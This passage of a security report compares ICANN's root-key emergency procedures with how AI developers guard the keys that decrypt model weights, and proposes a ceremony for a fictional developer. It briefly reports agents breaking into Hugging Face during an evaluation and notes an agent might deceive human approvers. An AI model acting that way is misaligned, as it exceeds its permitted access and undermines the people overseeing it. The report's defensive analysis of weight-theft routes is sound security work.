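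| Someone has stolen the key | A site is open, but the officers can't come | Staff | They drill the boxes if time is short, and destroy the old key if possible | A temporary key |
| Someone has stolen the key | Both sites are closed | Staff, with any officers who can come | They make a key in an HSM somewhere else | A temporary key |
| ICANN has lost the key | A site and a backup are available | Staff, officers and at least five share holders | They rebuild the key in another HSM | The existing root key |
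| ICANN has lost the key | A site is open, but no backup survives | Staff, officers and share holders | They make a key in a new HSM | A new root key |
| ICANN has lost the key | The share holders can't come, or both sites are closed | Staff, with any officers who can come | They make a key in a new HSM, or in one somewhere else | A temporary key |

In every case, staff must notify the officers before a ceremony, film it and write attestations. Staff who make a temporary key outside the facilities work without the safes and guarded rooms, and the procedure sets no minimum number of people for that session, so the film and attestations would be most of the evidence that nobody had copied the key. Once a facility and the necessary people are available again, ICANN holds an extraordinary ceremony, makes a permanent key and replaces the temporary one.

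The plan for a stolen key has staff destroy the old key before they make the new one, and it doesn't mention signing a revocation first. Only the old key can sign that revocation, so if staff destroyed every copy immediately, resolvers that rely on RFC 5011 would keep trusting the stolen key until their operators or a software update removed it. The plan should require staff to sign the revocation before they destroy the key.

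IANA wrote some of the procedure during the emergency of 2020. The change log shows that on 7 April IANA added the option of signing for an extended period, 16 days before staff used it. In November IANA added a step for storing the extra signatures securely and specified which managers must approve an emergency operation.

### Why a temporary key is a last resort

Staff can make a key in an afternoon, but getting resolvers to use it is much harder. Automatic updates under RFC 5011 must be signed with the old key, so if ICANN had lost that key, operators would have had to install the temporary key themselves or wait for a software update.

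Obser and Pels leave the root out of their recovery steps because a new root trust anchor takes considerably longer to spread than a signature lasts. KSK-2024 took more than a year to spread, even with automatic updates. Large public resolvers would probably have a temporary key within hours, but a forgotten school server or home router would not, and its users would lose service when the last old signature expired.

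Rebuilding the old key from a backup is far better than making a new one, because the public key stays the same and resolvers keep working without changes. Five share holders with sealed bags can spare operators around the world an emergency update, so the arrangement is worth keeping even though ICANN hopes never to use it.

A standby key that resolvers already trust would be better still. Davies raised the idea of publishing one in advance in 2020, and the current rollover has provided something close to it. While KSK-2024 was on standby, ICANN would still have had a working key that most resolvers trusted if a fault had disabled every Keyper. But both keys are in the same two buildings. Kühne (2020) points out in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, an article based on Davies's presentation, that a standby key should be kept somewhere else so that one event does not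 affect both, though a cheaper store might be easier to rob.

This protection is also intermittent. Once ICANN revokes KSK-2017, resolvers will have only KSK-2024 until ICANN publishes the next key and they accept it.

A temporary key doesn't help an AI developer, because a new key can't decrypt weights that the old one protects. The developer can recover them only with a second decryption method prepared before the failure.

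### Planning for the next failure

A backup site helps only if the people needed to run it can get there. In February 2020 the Culpeper site was working, but its officers were at home. In April ICANN moved the session from Culpeper to El Segundo because its staff lived nearby. ICANN could reduce this problem by letting some officers hold keys to boxes at both sites, though a thief would then need to corrupt fewer people.

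Davies also raised the possibility of adding sites, perhaps outside the United States. That would help during travel bans, but each facility is expensive and needs trained staff nearby. With three sites and four sessions a year, each site would go unused for about nine months at a time, so tampering could go unnoticed for longer.

Roland van Rijswijk-Deij, who had used HSMs for DNSSEC himself, asked in an online meeting whether officers could avoid travelling by authenticating themselves to the HSMs remotely (RIPE, 2020). Davies answered that ICANN's design keeps the credentials offline in a safe. Remote authentication would have made the April 2020 ceremony much simpler, but it would let hackers attack the officers' credentials from anywhere at any time.

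Signing further ahead is the least burdensome protection against a missed session. If every session signed two quarters, ICANN would have about five months to recover from a missed one, and staff would spend only a few more minutes signing. The drawback is that there would always be signatures and ZSKs made months earlier than necessary. ICANN has gone back to signing one quarter per session, which seems reasonable while it has two sites and can ask officers to mail their keys. It should still be ready to sign further ahead as soon as travel looks doubtful.

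Emergency access needs as much care as the locks. ICANN had a method for drilling the safe before it needed one, and a design that let staff sign alone, but no rule for when they should do so. The board's April 2020 plan supplied a rule for that session, with dates for moving from one option to the next and a named person or body to make each decision. The 2025 procedure is vaguer. It tells staff to postpone if there is "sufficient time" before the signatures expire, but doesn't specify how many days that is.

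A fixed number would not settle everything. ICANN went ahead without the officers 79 days before the deadline, though it could have waited several weeks to see whether travel resumed. Davies worried that staff might fall ill or lose access to the building in the meantime, which was reasonable at the time. But an employer that wanted to get rid of its outside key holders could make the same argument, so someone other than the staff should have to agree that an emergency is real.

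ICANN accepts these risks because, as Davies explains, it designed its system mainly to prevent undetected access. If ICANN knows that someone has accessed a key, it can replace the key. An AI developer has no such remedy for stolen weights, so its emergency procedure can't rely on recording a break-in.

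## How keys that decrypt model weights are used

A developer that can't undo a theft has to prevent it, and how much a key ceremony would help depends on where the key and the weights go when a server loads a model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, traces that route in detail. The paper describes a reference design, and Anthropic says it is still researching and building the technology, so Claude's servers may get their keys differently today.

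### From encrypted storage to the GPU

The design assumes that an attacker may control the server's operating system, its network connection and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The server therefore decrypts the weights only inside an enclave, an area of memory that the hardware stops every other program, including the operating system, from accessing.

1. The developer puts the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key in ordinary storage. The wrapping key stays in a key service.
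2. A server that is about to run the model starts an enclave and copies both into it.
3. The server's hardware hashes the software it has started and signs the hashes. This signed statement is an attestation. It also contains a public key that the enclave has just generated.
4. The enclave sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to the key service.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with its list of approved software. If they match, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
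6. The enclave recovers the data key and decrypts the weights.
7. The weights go into the memory of the GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's calculations.

People decide beforehand which software the key service will accept, and the service then releases keys to that software automatically. Fortanix, which sells key services, advertises that its product releases keys "with no human in the loop and no operator override possible". NVIDIA publishes a similar architecture, built partly with Fortanix's components, that is meant to let companies run another developer's model in their own data centres without being able to copy it.

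The comparison in step 5 serves the same purpose as the hash check on ICANN's start-up media but covers more, because an attestation includes the software that runs before the operating system. A matching hash shows only that somebody approved this version. If the approved version has a bug that lets an attacker read the enclave's memory, it will still receive the key. Anyone who stole the private key that signs the attestations could also forge them, so the developer's secret depends on a hardware maker or cloud provider guarding that key. The top key in the attestation's signing chain probably signs rarely, which would make it a better candidate for an ICANN-style ceremony than the wrapping key.

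The last step can expose the weights in more than one place, depending on the GPU.

| How the weights reach the GPU | Where they are unencrypted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU passes its own attestation, gets the key and decrypts the weights itself | GPU memory | The GPU must be able to protect itself without help from the main processor |
| An enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU | The enclave and GPU memory | A flaw in either one exposes the weights |
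| An enclave on the main processor controls a GPU that has no such protection | The enclave, GPU memory and the connection between them | Someone may be able to read the weights on their way to the GPU |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that the protections in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depend on an enclave in the main processor, and that makers of commercial chips do not claim their chips can withstand physical attacks. In every arrangement the GPU needs the weights unencrypted, because computing on encrypted numbers is not yet practical for models of this size.

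### Who can change the list

An attacker can decrypt model weights by changing the rules of the key service that protects them. Suppose he takes over an administrator's account at a developer that uses its cloud provider's key service. He finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the service's rules to let his own account decrypt, and requests the data key. This gives him the weights even though the wrapping key never leaves its hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that anyone who can edit the rules can, in effect, decrypt the model.

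They compare three places to run the key service.

| Location | Advantage | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own service | Convenient, and may support attestation already | The provider, or anyone who takes over the developer's account, could change the rules |
| A machine the developer owns | Someone with only the cloud account can't change the rules | The developer has to build the service securely, check attestations correctly and connect it over an outside network |
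| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves the enclave | It is hard to build, partly because an enclave may have no permanent storage |

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's recommendations for the most dangerous models effectively require the third option. A ceremony would then have little to do with the key itself, since no person would hold a card or a share of it. Backups also become harder, because a power cut destroys a key that exists only in an enclave's working memory, and the developer then needs some other protected copy of the weights to start again.

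The developer also needs to remove withdrawn programs from the list of approved software. If an enclave program withdrawn for a security flaw stays on the list, an attacker can start it, exploit the flaw and get the key. ICANN has more difficulty retiring an old root key, because it can't remove the key from resolvers that other people run. A developer that remembers to delete an entry can do so in minutes, because it runs its own key service.

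Enclave programs should need approval much less often than they decrypt weights. The program only loads and runs models, so a well-designed one could serve many models without changing often. Decryptions are too frequent for each to have a ceremony, but each change to the list of approved programs could have one.

### What developers and researchers have published

In *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023), Anthropic argued that nobody should have standing access to an AI developer's critical systems. It said staff should have to ask a co-worker for access, give a business reason and lose the access after a set time.

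The following year the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which gave developers and governments a shared vocabulary of five security levels. The highest, SL5, is meant to withstand the most capable states. The report identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, from Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. For SL4 and SL5, RAND called for enclaves that resist physical attack, run only audited and signed code, and generate and store the weights' key themselves. Sella Nevo, who also co-wrote the report, told VentureBeat that models could plausibly have significant national security importance within two years. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has since proposed a national programme to reach that level.

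Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes an automated version of the 2023 rule. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Unlike an ICANN session, the process doesn't appear to require the two people to be in the same room. It covers staff access, not a server's routine requests for a key.

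Anthropic designed these measures to protect against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excluded from their scope states that target the company specifically and "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defined as people who already have access to the systems that process weights or can ask for it. ICANN's quorums and separate safes protect against such insiders. Two-party control makes theft harder for one of them acting alone, but Anthropic does not claim that it protects the weights from them.

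Thiergart and colleagues go further. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025 and aims to enable AI developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In their draft, they ask each developer to decide which operations on its most sensitive models, and on the keys protecting them, will need two people's approval. If the operation involves weights, at least one of the two must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The developer can enforce the rule by dividing a cryptographic secret between people or by using software that waits for several approvals. Two authorised people must also be present whenever anyone is in the restricted areas. The contributors they thank include the chief information security officer of OpenAI, a former holder of that post at Google DeepMind and several Anthropic staff, though being listed does not imply endorsement.

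RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposed purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, with one-way data links, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. RAND maintains that developers could build them with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions would make them impractical for most other uses. Such a facility would be well suited to a key ceremony because its software would rarely change, so it would need few new approvals.

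These documents cover who may approve access and how to verify a machine before giving it the key, but none describes a key ceremony, a scripted session in which witnesses watch staff generate, copy or destroy a wrapping key. Developers may hold such ceremonies privately, as most certificate authorities do.

### A limit that stops weights but not keys

Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave the secure systems that contain model weights, a control it considered unusual. The limit means that larger models take longer to steal. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce such a limit, so that it holds even if an attacker has taken over the software.

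The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, also called parameters. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. A thief who could use the whole outgoing connection would need the following times to copy it.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
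| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

At the slowest of these speeds, staff have three months to notice. But the limit does almost nothing to protect a data key, since a common 256-bit key would get out in less than a thousandth of a second.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect developers to keep the encrypted weights in less secure places, such as cloud storage. A thief could copy the encrypted file from there at full speed, then smuggle the data key past the limit on outgoing data and decrypt the file elsewhere. The two defences work together only if the encrypted copies are also behind the limit, or if the data key cannot leave the enclave.

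The limit would also make it harder to move weights between data centres. Thiergart and colleagues would let developers move anything too large for the limit only on encrypted physical media. Couriers would then carry the weights, as they carried backups of the root key between Culpeper and El Segundo, and the developer would need similar rules for seals and custody.

### Signing ahead and decrypting on demand

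ICANN can sign a whole quarter's keys in one session because it knows in advance which ones it needs. A developer can't decrypt ahead like this because nobody knows which servers will fail, and a decrypted data key could be stolen before a server needed it. If the developer runs 500 copies of a model and each restarts once a week, the key service has to answer a request every 20 minutes on average, day and night. Many of the requests may come from buildings the developer doesn't own, since, as *CloakLM* (2026) notes, companies run finished models on rented chips in shared and widely scattered data centres. Gathering seven people for each request isn't feasible.

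For particularly risky models with few users, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server has to decrypt the weights. Of their suggestions, this is the closest to ICANN's practice. It gives an intruder less time to send false requests, but if someone has to connect the service by hand, a server that crashes overnight stays down until somebody arrives. An automatic connection avoids the wait, but an intruder might be able to trigger it too.

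Another design does allow some work in advance. *Tessera* (2026), a proposal for running models on small devices outside data centres, gives each device a private key that the manufacturer burns into the chip. The developer encrypts the model's key so that only that chip can decrypt it, and includes a hash of the one application allowed to use it. The chip checks the application and loads the key into registers that its main processor can't read.

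A developer could adapt this to its own servers by preparing 500 such packages in one supervised session and locking its master key away afterwards. The servers could then restart without consulting a key service. But the developer would lose an important control, because a package already on a server would probably keep working after the developer stopped trusting that machine. Each replacement server would also need a new package, so the developer would have to make spares or hold another session.

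### A theft with no replacement key

Stolen weights remain useful without anyone's trust, whereas a stolen root key loses its value as resolvers stop trusting it. According to *CloakLM*, a competitor could run or adapt stolen weights at negligible extra cost. Anthropic worries more about misuse, because a thief could run the model on his own machines, without Anthropic's monitoring and safeguards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) adds that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

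A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, but a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon remains dangerous however old it is.

The developer therefore needs alarms that go off during the theft, and time to respond to them. A limit that lengthens the copying from 13 minutes to 22 hours provides some of that time.

Theft of the encrypted file leaves the developer in a better position. A thief may keep the file for years, hoping to get the key later or for someone to break the cipher, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Changing the wrapping key may not prevent this, but destroying every copy of the keys that open the stolen file makes it useless unless the cipher is broken.

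Destroying keys may thus be worth more to an AI developer than to ICANN. It also suits a ceremony, because it happens rarely, nobody is waiting for a server to start, and witnesses can account for each known copy. Separate keys for each model would limit the damage if one key leaked and make destruction easier, since staff could destroy a retired model's keys without touching the others.

### What outsiders can't see

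Unlike a signature, a decryption leaves no public trace. If the key service sent a data key to the wrong machine, the only record might be a line in its own log.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key for this reason. The log should be stored where the key service's administrators can't edit it, because the intruder at DigiNotar altered the logs on the company's certificate servers. Staff could then compare the log with the list of servers they meant to start. In the example of 500 weekly restarts, they would need to explain a week with 501 releases. The extra release might come from a harmless crash, but an outsider wouldn't know to ask about it.

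Filming a session is also harder. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues forbids cameras, microphones and video conferencing in any area where people process or store protected models and secrets. ICANN relies on all three to let outsiders follow its ceremonies. A developer that followed the draft would have to make an exception for sessions involving the key or rely on paper records and the people in the room. The rule is reasonable, since a camera recording a ceremony could also record a secret on a screen.

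### Weights outside the key's protection

Once the weights are in memory, an attacker who gets into the approved software or attaches a probe to the hardware can copy them without the key. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that individually permitted operations can be combined to move the weights out. They propose allowing only tested and signed code near the weights, encrypting the traffic between GPUs, and having the chips detect tampering and perhaps erase their data in response.

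Even a perfect ceremony for the wrapping key cannot protect unencrypted copies of the weights. Unless training takes place inside an enclave, it leaves such copies in the developer's storage, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying them once the encrypted version is ready. Backups can also defeat the design if they are less secure than the servers. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

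AI agents have made the risk from software inside a developer's systems more concrete. According to an August report by METR, which tests AI systems, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. If changing the list of approved software required people to insert cards by hand, an agent couldn't make the change alone, but it might deceive them about what they were approving. The requirement also wouldn't stop an agent running where the weights were unencrypted.

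## A worked ceremony for a weight-decryption key

Larkfield is a fictional AI developer. The plan for its keys is an original proposal that combines practices from ICANN, the certificate authorities, Apple and Microsoft. Larkfield has two sites, North and South, 300 kilometres apart. Like the developer in the earlier example, it runs 500 copies of one sensitive model, and each copy restarts about once a week.

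### Two jobs for a quorum

Larkfield's quorum could control the key itself or the rules for releasing it. Controlling the key is closer to what ICANN does. This design, which this report calls quarterly unlocking, keeps a root wrapping key in an offline HSM that leaves its safe four times a year.

1. Before each session, the online HSMs at both sites generate new working key pairs and send out the public halves, much as Verisign sends ICANN its next ZSKs.
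2. Three card holders activate the offline HSM.
3. The offline HSM decrypts the data key internally, encrypts it again under each new working key and outputs the results.
4. Staff lock the offline HSM away. The online HSMs decrypt the data key for servers until the quarter ends, then delete their working keys.

Alternatively, the quorum approves a signed list of software that may receive the data key, and nobody has to unlock anything during normal work.

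1. The HSMs at each site generate their own wrapping key, which stays online, and Larkfield keeps a copy of the data key encrypted under each.
2. Three approvers sign a list of the programs that may receive the data key, giving the hash of each.
3. The HSMs accept a list only if it has three valid signatures and a higher serial number than the last one.
4. When a server requests the key, an HSM compares the server's attestation with the list and releases the data key if they match.

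The serial number stops an intruder from reloading an old list that still includes a withdrawn program.

Quarterly unlocking, a practice borrowed from signing, works less well for decryption. Resolvers check the date on a DNSSEC signature and reject it if it has expired, but nobody checks the date on a stolen working key. Short-lived keys reduce the time in which a key can be stolen, but they offer no protection after a theft.

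Quarterly unlocking also lets whoever administers the online HSMs edit the list of approved programs, which is an easy way to get the data key. The signed list prevents this. An expiry date also works on the signed list, because the HSM checks it.

### Apple's destroyed cards

Apple has already built HSMs whose rules nobody can change. The system, called Cloud Key Vault, protects iCloud Keychain, which stores users' passwords. *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* describes clusters of HSMs that guard a recovery record for each user. According to Apple, the user's device encrypts the record's contents with both the user's security code and the cluster's public key, so the HSMs can't open it without the code.

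A user who has lost her devices signs in, answers a text message and proves that she knows her code. Each HSM in the cluster separately checks that she has attempts left, and a majority must agree before the cluster decrypts the record. After the tenth failed attempt, the cluster destroys the record.

Such a limit is useful only if nobody can raise it. Apple put it in the HSMs' firmware and destroyed the administrator cards that permitted firmware changes. If anyone tries to alter the firmware or get at the private key, the cluster deletes the key. The affected users then receive a message and can enrol again.

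Larkfield could put the three-signature rule in firmware and destroy the cards in the same way. A criminal who took over an administrator's account would then have no setting to change. But Larkfield couldn't fix a firmware bug without setting up new HSMs. It would also need a supplier that lets customers install their own firmware, and an independent reviewer for that firmware.

Apple can tolerate deletion because users usually still have their passwords on a phone or laptop and can enrol them again. A developer would lose the weights if the only copy could not be decrypted without the deleted key.

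When Apple presented the design at the Black Hat security conference in 2016, some critics thought it had conceded its argument with the FBI over access to encrypted data. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, disagreed in *Does Apple's Cloud Key Vault Answer the Key Escrow Question?* (2016). He accepted that Apple had valid business reasons but thought it was taking a serious risk with backup copies of keys. Larkfield would take the same kind of risk with any recovery copy it made.

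### Microsoft's quorum for recovery

Azure Managed HSM, a cloud service that gives each customer a separate HSM, puts much more emphasis on recovery. Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* explains that customers cannot use their HSM until they download its security domain, an encrypted file that includes the HSM's backup, user credentials and keys. They supply at least three public keys and choose how many of the matching private keys are needed to open the file, which Microsoft cannot rebuild if it is lost.

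If a disaster destroys the HSM, the customer follows Microsoft's recovery guide to create a new one, switch it to a recovery mode and download an exchange key. This public key presumably lets the holders encrypt the security domain so that only the new HSM can read it.

Someone who gets the file, enough of the private keys and a backup of the customer's keys can build her own HSM and decrypt the customer's data, whatever rules the original HSM enforced. Microsoft therefore treats a lost security domain as a compromised one, and the customer has to decrypt everything with the old HSM and move to a new HSM. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) similarly lists stolen equipment under both the loss and the compromise of the root key.

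Microsoft's advice on the holders is mostly worth copying. It recommends generating the private keys on an air-gapped system or the customer's own HSM, then keeping each key on its own offline storage device, in a safe in a different place from the others. Microsoft also recommends a quorum of at least three, but its example lets any two of four employees open the file. Larkfield should require at least three.

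### A thief, an insider and a fire

| Event | Quarterly unlocking | Signed list |
|---|---|---|
| A thief carries off an online HSM | It contains the quarter's working key and releases the data key under rules that its administrators can change | It contains a wrapping key but releases the data key only to listed programs, until the list expires |
| A thief empties both safes at one site | He has the root wrapping key's HSM and the cards, but not the PINs | He has signing cards without PINs, and no key that decrypts anything |
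| An HSM administrator is dishonest | He adds his own program to the list and gets the data key | He can stop the service but can't add a program |
| Three card holders are dishonest, along with enough staff to open the room and safes | They use the offline HSM to give themselves the data key | They approve a program that leaks the data key |
| A fire destroys one site | The other site carries on, and hosts the next session | The other site carries on, and hosts the next session |
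| Fires destroy both sites | The weights are lost unless a backup of the root wrapping key exists elsewhere | The weights are lost unless another way to decrypt the data key exists elsewhere |

The best reason to prefer the signed list is that it protects better against a dishonest administrator. Under quarterly unlocking he can act alone, and the safes, cards and witnesses don't stop him. With the signed list, he would have to deceive three approvers or find a flaw in a program they had already approved.

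A stolen HSM is a problem in both designs. Even with a signed list, a thief could connect the HSM to a server in his own laboratory, start an approved program and attack the server's memory once it held the weights. Larkfield's HSMs should therefore erase their wrapping key if anyone unplugs or moves them. ICANN couldn't use such a sensitive trigger, because it unplugs its HSMs after every session. If the HSMs at one Larkfield site erased their wrapping key, those at the other site would still have their own. But someone who triggered the erasure at both sites would prevent any restart until Larkfield recovered the data key another way.

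Neither design catches a programmer who hides a back door in an approved program, but the signed list at least sets a fixed time when someone else has to look at the program.

Larkfield should use the signed list for daily work and keep one offline key for recovery only. Quarterly unlocking would suit a model with few users and a few servers that almost never restart. The online HSMs could then stay off between restarts, and the list would matter less.

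### A recovery key in nine pieces

The recovery key is a key pair. The online HSMs hold its public half and use it to encrypt a recovery copy of each data key. Encryption doesn't require the private half, so Larkfield can add a new model without assembling a quorum. Staff lock the recovery copies in the equipment safes at both sites and in a bank vault in a third city.

The private half exists only as shares. ICANN can make a new root key if its own share arrangement fails, but Larkfield would permanently lose the weights if its HSMs and its recovery arrangement both failed. The table assumes that each holder has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the rate that ICANN's policy authority uses, and that each share has a 10% chance of being lost or unreadable when Larkfield needs it.

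| Shares needed | Chance that enough holders are dishonest | Chance that too few shares work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 370 |
| 5 of 7, ICANN's rule | 1 in 166,000 | 1 in 39 |
| 5 of 9 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 1,100 |

Requiring five of nine holders is the best compromise for Larkfield. Collusion is more likely than under ICANN's rule, but the conspirators would also need staff to open a safe or the bank vault to get a recovery copy. The figures assume that holders act independently, so Larkfield should choose people who don't share a manager or an office.

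ICANN has to keep the same root key at both of its sites because resolvers trust only one public key. Larkfield doesn't have this constraint, so it can encrypt the same data key under North's wrapping key, South's wrapping key and the recovery key. The wrapping keys never travel, so Larkfield needs no couriers for them.

Its other choices follow precedents less closely.

| Larkfield's choice | Precedent | What Larkfield changes |
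|---|---|---|
| Any three of seven approvers can sign the list | ICANN's crypto officers | Each approver signs with her own key, as Sigstore's holders do, and the HSMs count the signatures |
| Approvers' cards have secret PINs and lock after ten wrong tries | Apple's ten attempts | An approver who forgets her PIN needs a new card, but no key is lost |
| Each approver has a card at both sites | The matching credentials for ICANN's Luna HSMs | The HSMs count people, so one approver's two cards give one signature |
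| The list expires after 150 days | IANA's ban on routine signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead | Quarterly sessions leave about 59 days to recover from a missed one |
| Nobody can change the HSMs' firmware | Apple's destroyed cards | The recovery key lets Larkfield move its data keys to new HSMs |
| Two employees can remove a program from the list at any time | None | Only additions need the quorum |

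Because two employees can remove a program, two dishonest ones could stop the service. Larkfield can accept this risk because, unlike a theft of weights, an outage is temporary.

The list should also name the three public keys under which the HSMs may encrypt a data key. Otherwise an insider could add his own as a fourth. Three dishonest approvers could still add one, so the approvers have as much power over the weights as the recovery holders do.

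### Setting up the keys

Before the first quarterly session, Larkfield holds one longer session at each site.

1. Staff install HSMs that have passed an acceptance test and load the final firmware and the approvers' public keys.
2. The site's HSMs generate a wrapping key.
3. At the first site only, an offline HSM generates the recovery key and splits the private half into nine shares. The holders rebuild it twice, so that everyone uses her share at least once. Staff then erase it from the HSM.
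4. A witness reads out the fingerprint of the recovery key's public half, and everyone compares it with the fingerprint on each online HSM's screen.
5. Staff check that the HSMs reject a list with only two signatures. Then they destroy the administrator cards in front of everyone.

Step 4 prevents the worst substitution, in which an insider replaces the recovery key's public half with his own. The HSMs would then encrypt every future data key in a form that he could open, and nothing would look wrong until somebody tried a recovery. Staff have to do the test in step 5 before they destroy the cards, because they can't fix a firmware mistake afterwards.

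### The quarterly session, step by step

Ten people attend. Nine fill the roles that IANA requires for a signing, with three approvers in place of the crypto officers. The tenth is a reviewer who takes the role of Verisign's representative. She has rebuilt the new program from its source code without help from the people who wrote it.

Two of the ceremony's rules come from Packet Clearing House. People who handle equipment wear short sleeves or roll up their sleeves, and anyone may ask a question at any time. Each question goes into the record.

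| Step | People | Quorum or rule | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rebuild the new program, two weeks ahead | Its developer and the reviewer | They work separately | Both get the same hash | The hashes differ |
| 2. Rehearse the script with test cards | Ceremony administrator, one witness | Both attend | A test HSM rejects a list with two signatures | The HSM accepts it |
| 3. Enter the room and set the clocks | All ten | At least two authorised people stay until the end | Attendees introduce any stranger, and the door log shows only announced visits | An unexplained person or entry |
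| 4. Open the equipment safe | Its controller, ceremony administrator, one witness | All three | Bag numbers for the laptop, start-up media and test HSM match the log | A wrong number or damaged seal |
| 5. Open the credentials safe | Its controller, ceremony administrator, one witness | All three | All seven approvers' bags match the log, including those of absent approvers | A wrong number or damaged seal |
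| 6. Check the start-up media | System administrator | Everyone watches | A separate computer produces the hash printed in the script | Any difference |
| 7. Start the offline laptop | Ceremony administrator | Both witnesses watch | It has no network connection and shows the right time | A connection or a wrong time |
| 8. Load the proposed list | Ceremony administrator, three approvers | Each approver can explain each change | The screen shows only the changes in the script | An extra or missing line |
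| 9. Read out the list's hash as words | Reviewer | Everyone listens | Her words match the screen | One wrong word |
| 10. Work out what else the changes would admit | System administrator, one approver | Both agree | The script names every server group and account affected | Something that nobody meant to admit |
| 11. Sign the list | Three approvers | 3 of 7 | The card reader's own screen shows the same hash as the laptop | The screens differ |
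| 12. Sign a fallback list | Three approvers | 3 of 7 | The older program has no known security flaw | A known flaw |
| 13. Try both lists on the test HSM | Ceremony administrator, system administrator | Both witnesses watch | It releases a dummy key to the approved program and refuses an altered one | Either result is wrong |
| 14. Seal the equipment and lock both safes | Ceremony administrator, both controllers | Both witnesses sign the log | The log has every new bag number | A missing item or number |
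| 15. Load the list at one site, then at the other a day later | System administrator, one witness | Both attend | Each HSM shows the hash from step 9, and restarted servers receive the key | A different hash or failed restarts |

A failure at step 6, 9 or 11 ends the session because it could be a sign of an attack. At other steps the ceremony administrator may be able to record an exception and continue. Step 10 is there because, in the case involving JPRS's certificates, SECOM's staff approved one thing and unintentionally admitted others.

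Suppose the list from step 11 has serial number 41 and the fallback has 42. If servers at the first site fail to restart in step 15, staff load list 42 there and the servers return to the older program. The second site has not changed anything yet, so it keeps working throughout. If list 41 works, the fallback stays in a sealed bag in the equipment safe. It becomes unusable once the HSMs accept the next quarter's list, number 43, because they will never accept 42 after that.

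A thief who stole list 42 in the meantime could move servers back to the older program, but would gain little unless that program had a flaw. Staff should therefore destroy the fallback as soon as anyone finds a flaw in the program.

Urgent repairs can't wait for the next scheduled ceremony. IANA requires ICANN to be able to hold a ceremony with 30 days' notice, which is too slow if researchers find a security flaw in the only program on the list. Larkfield should aim to bring three approvers and the rest of the group together within three days. Until they meet, it must either remove the flawed program, which prevents restarts, or leave the flaw open to attack. If the weights are as sensitive as Larkfield thinks, it should remove the program.

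### What the sessions cost

IANA's 2026 agendas allowed five hours for the February ceremony, four and a half for April's, four for August's and four and a half for November's. That makes 18 hours a year, an average of four and a half per session. ICANN's ceremonies would take 162 person-hours a year with the minimum of nine people, and 252 with the fourteen who usually attend.

The agendas leave out smaller sessions. Staff maintained both safes at Culpeper the day before the April ceremony, and tested new HSMs in separate sessions alongside the February and November ceremonies. IANA doesn't give the length of these sessions, but the main camera's files for them are about 38% as large as its files for the four ceremonies. If file size is a fair guide to time, the sessions add about seven hours. November's HSM test produced a larger file than the ceremony itself.

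Larkfield's yearly total, using these figures and IANA's headcounts from 2022, would be about 415 person-hours.

| Work | Sessions a year | People | Hours per session | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly signing | 4 | 10 | 4.5 | 180 |
| Urgent additions to the list | 2 | 10 | 4.5 | 90 |
| Rehearsals | 6 | 2 | 4.5 | 54 |
| Recovery practice | 1 | 14 | 4.5 | 63 |
| Equipment tests and safe maintenance | Several | 4 | 7 in all | 28 |
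| Total | | | | 415 |

This is about a quarter of one employee's working year. At $200 an hour it would cost $83,000, not counting travel, script-writing, the rooms or review of the program. The custom firmware would probably cost more than the sessions.

Real sessions can take more time than the agendas suggest. The figures in Filip (2023), *Root Zone KSK ceremony*, add up to 84 person-hours for the May 2022 session and 66.5 for the April 2023 session. If all six of Larkfield's signing sessions took as many person-hours as the one in 2022, the yearly total would be about 650 person-hours.

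Quarterly unlocking would take about 307 person-hours, a saving of 108 hours, because changes to the list wouldn't require a session. That saving isn't worth leaving the list unprotected.

The number of changes affects the total most. Each extra session adds 54 person-hours, including its rehearsal. With one session a month, the total would be about 740 person-hours, and with one a week, about 2,900. Weekly sessions would also make the approvers careless, because they would stop listening closely to the 32 words. The plan therefore suits a small loading program that changes a few times a year. Engineers who want to change their code every day would have to keep it out of the part that handles the key.

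### Which of ICANN's practices to keep

Larkfield should adopt the script. It should also copy IANA's practice of classing every exception to a script as an incident and starting the incident procedure. This is a nuisance when the exception is a typing error, but it gives staff a reason to correct the next script.

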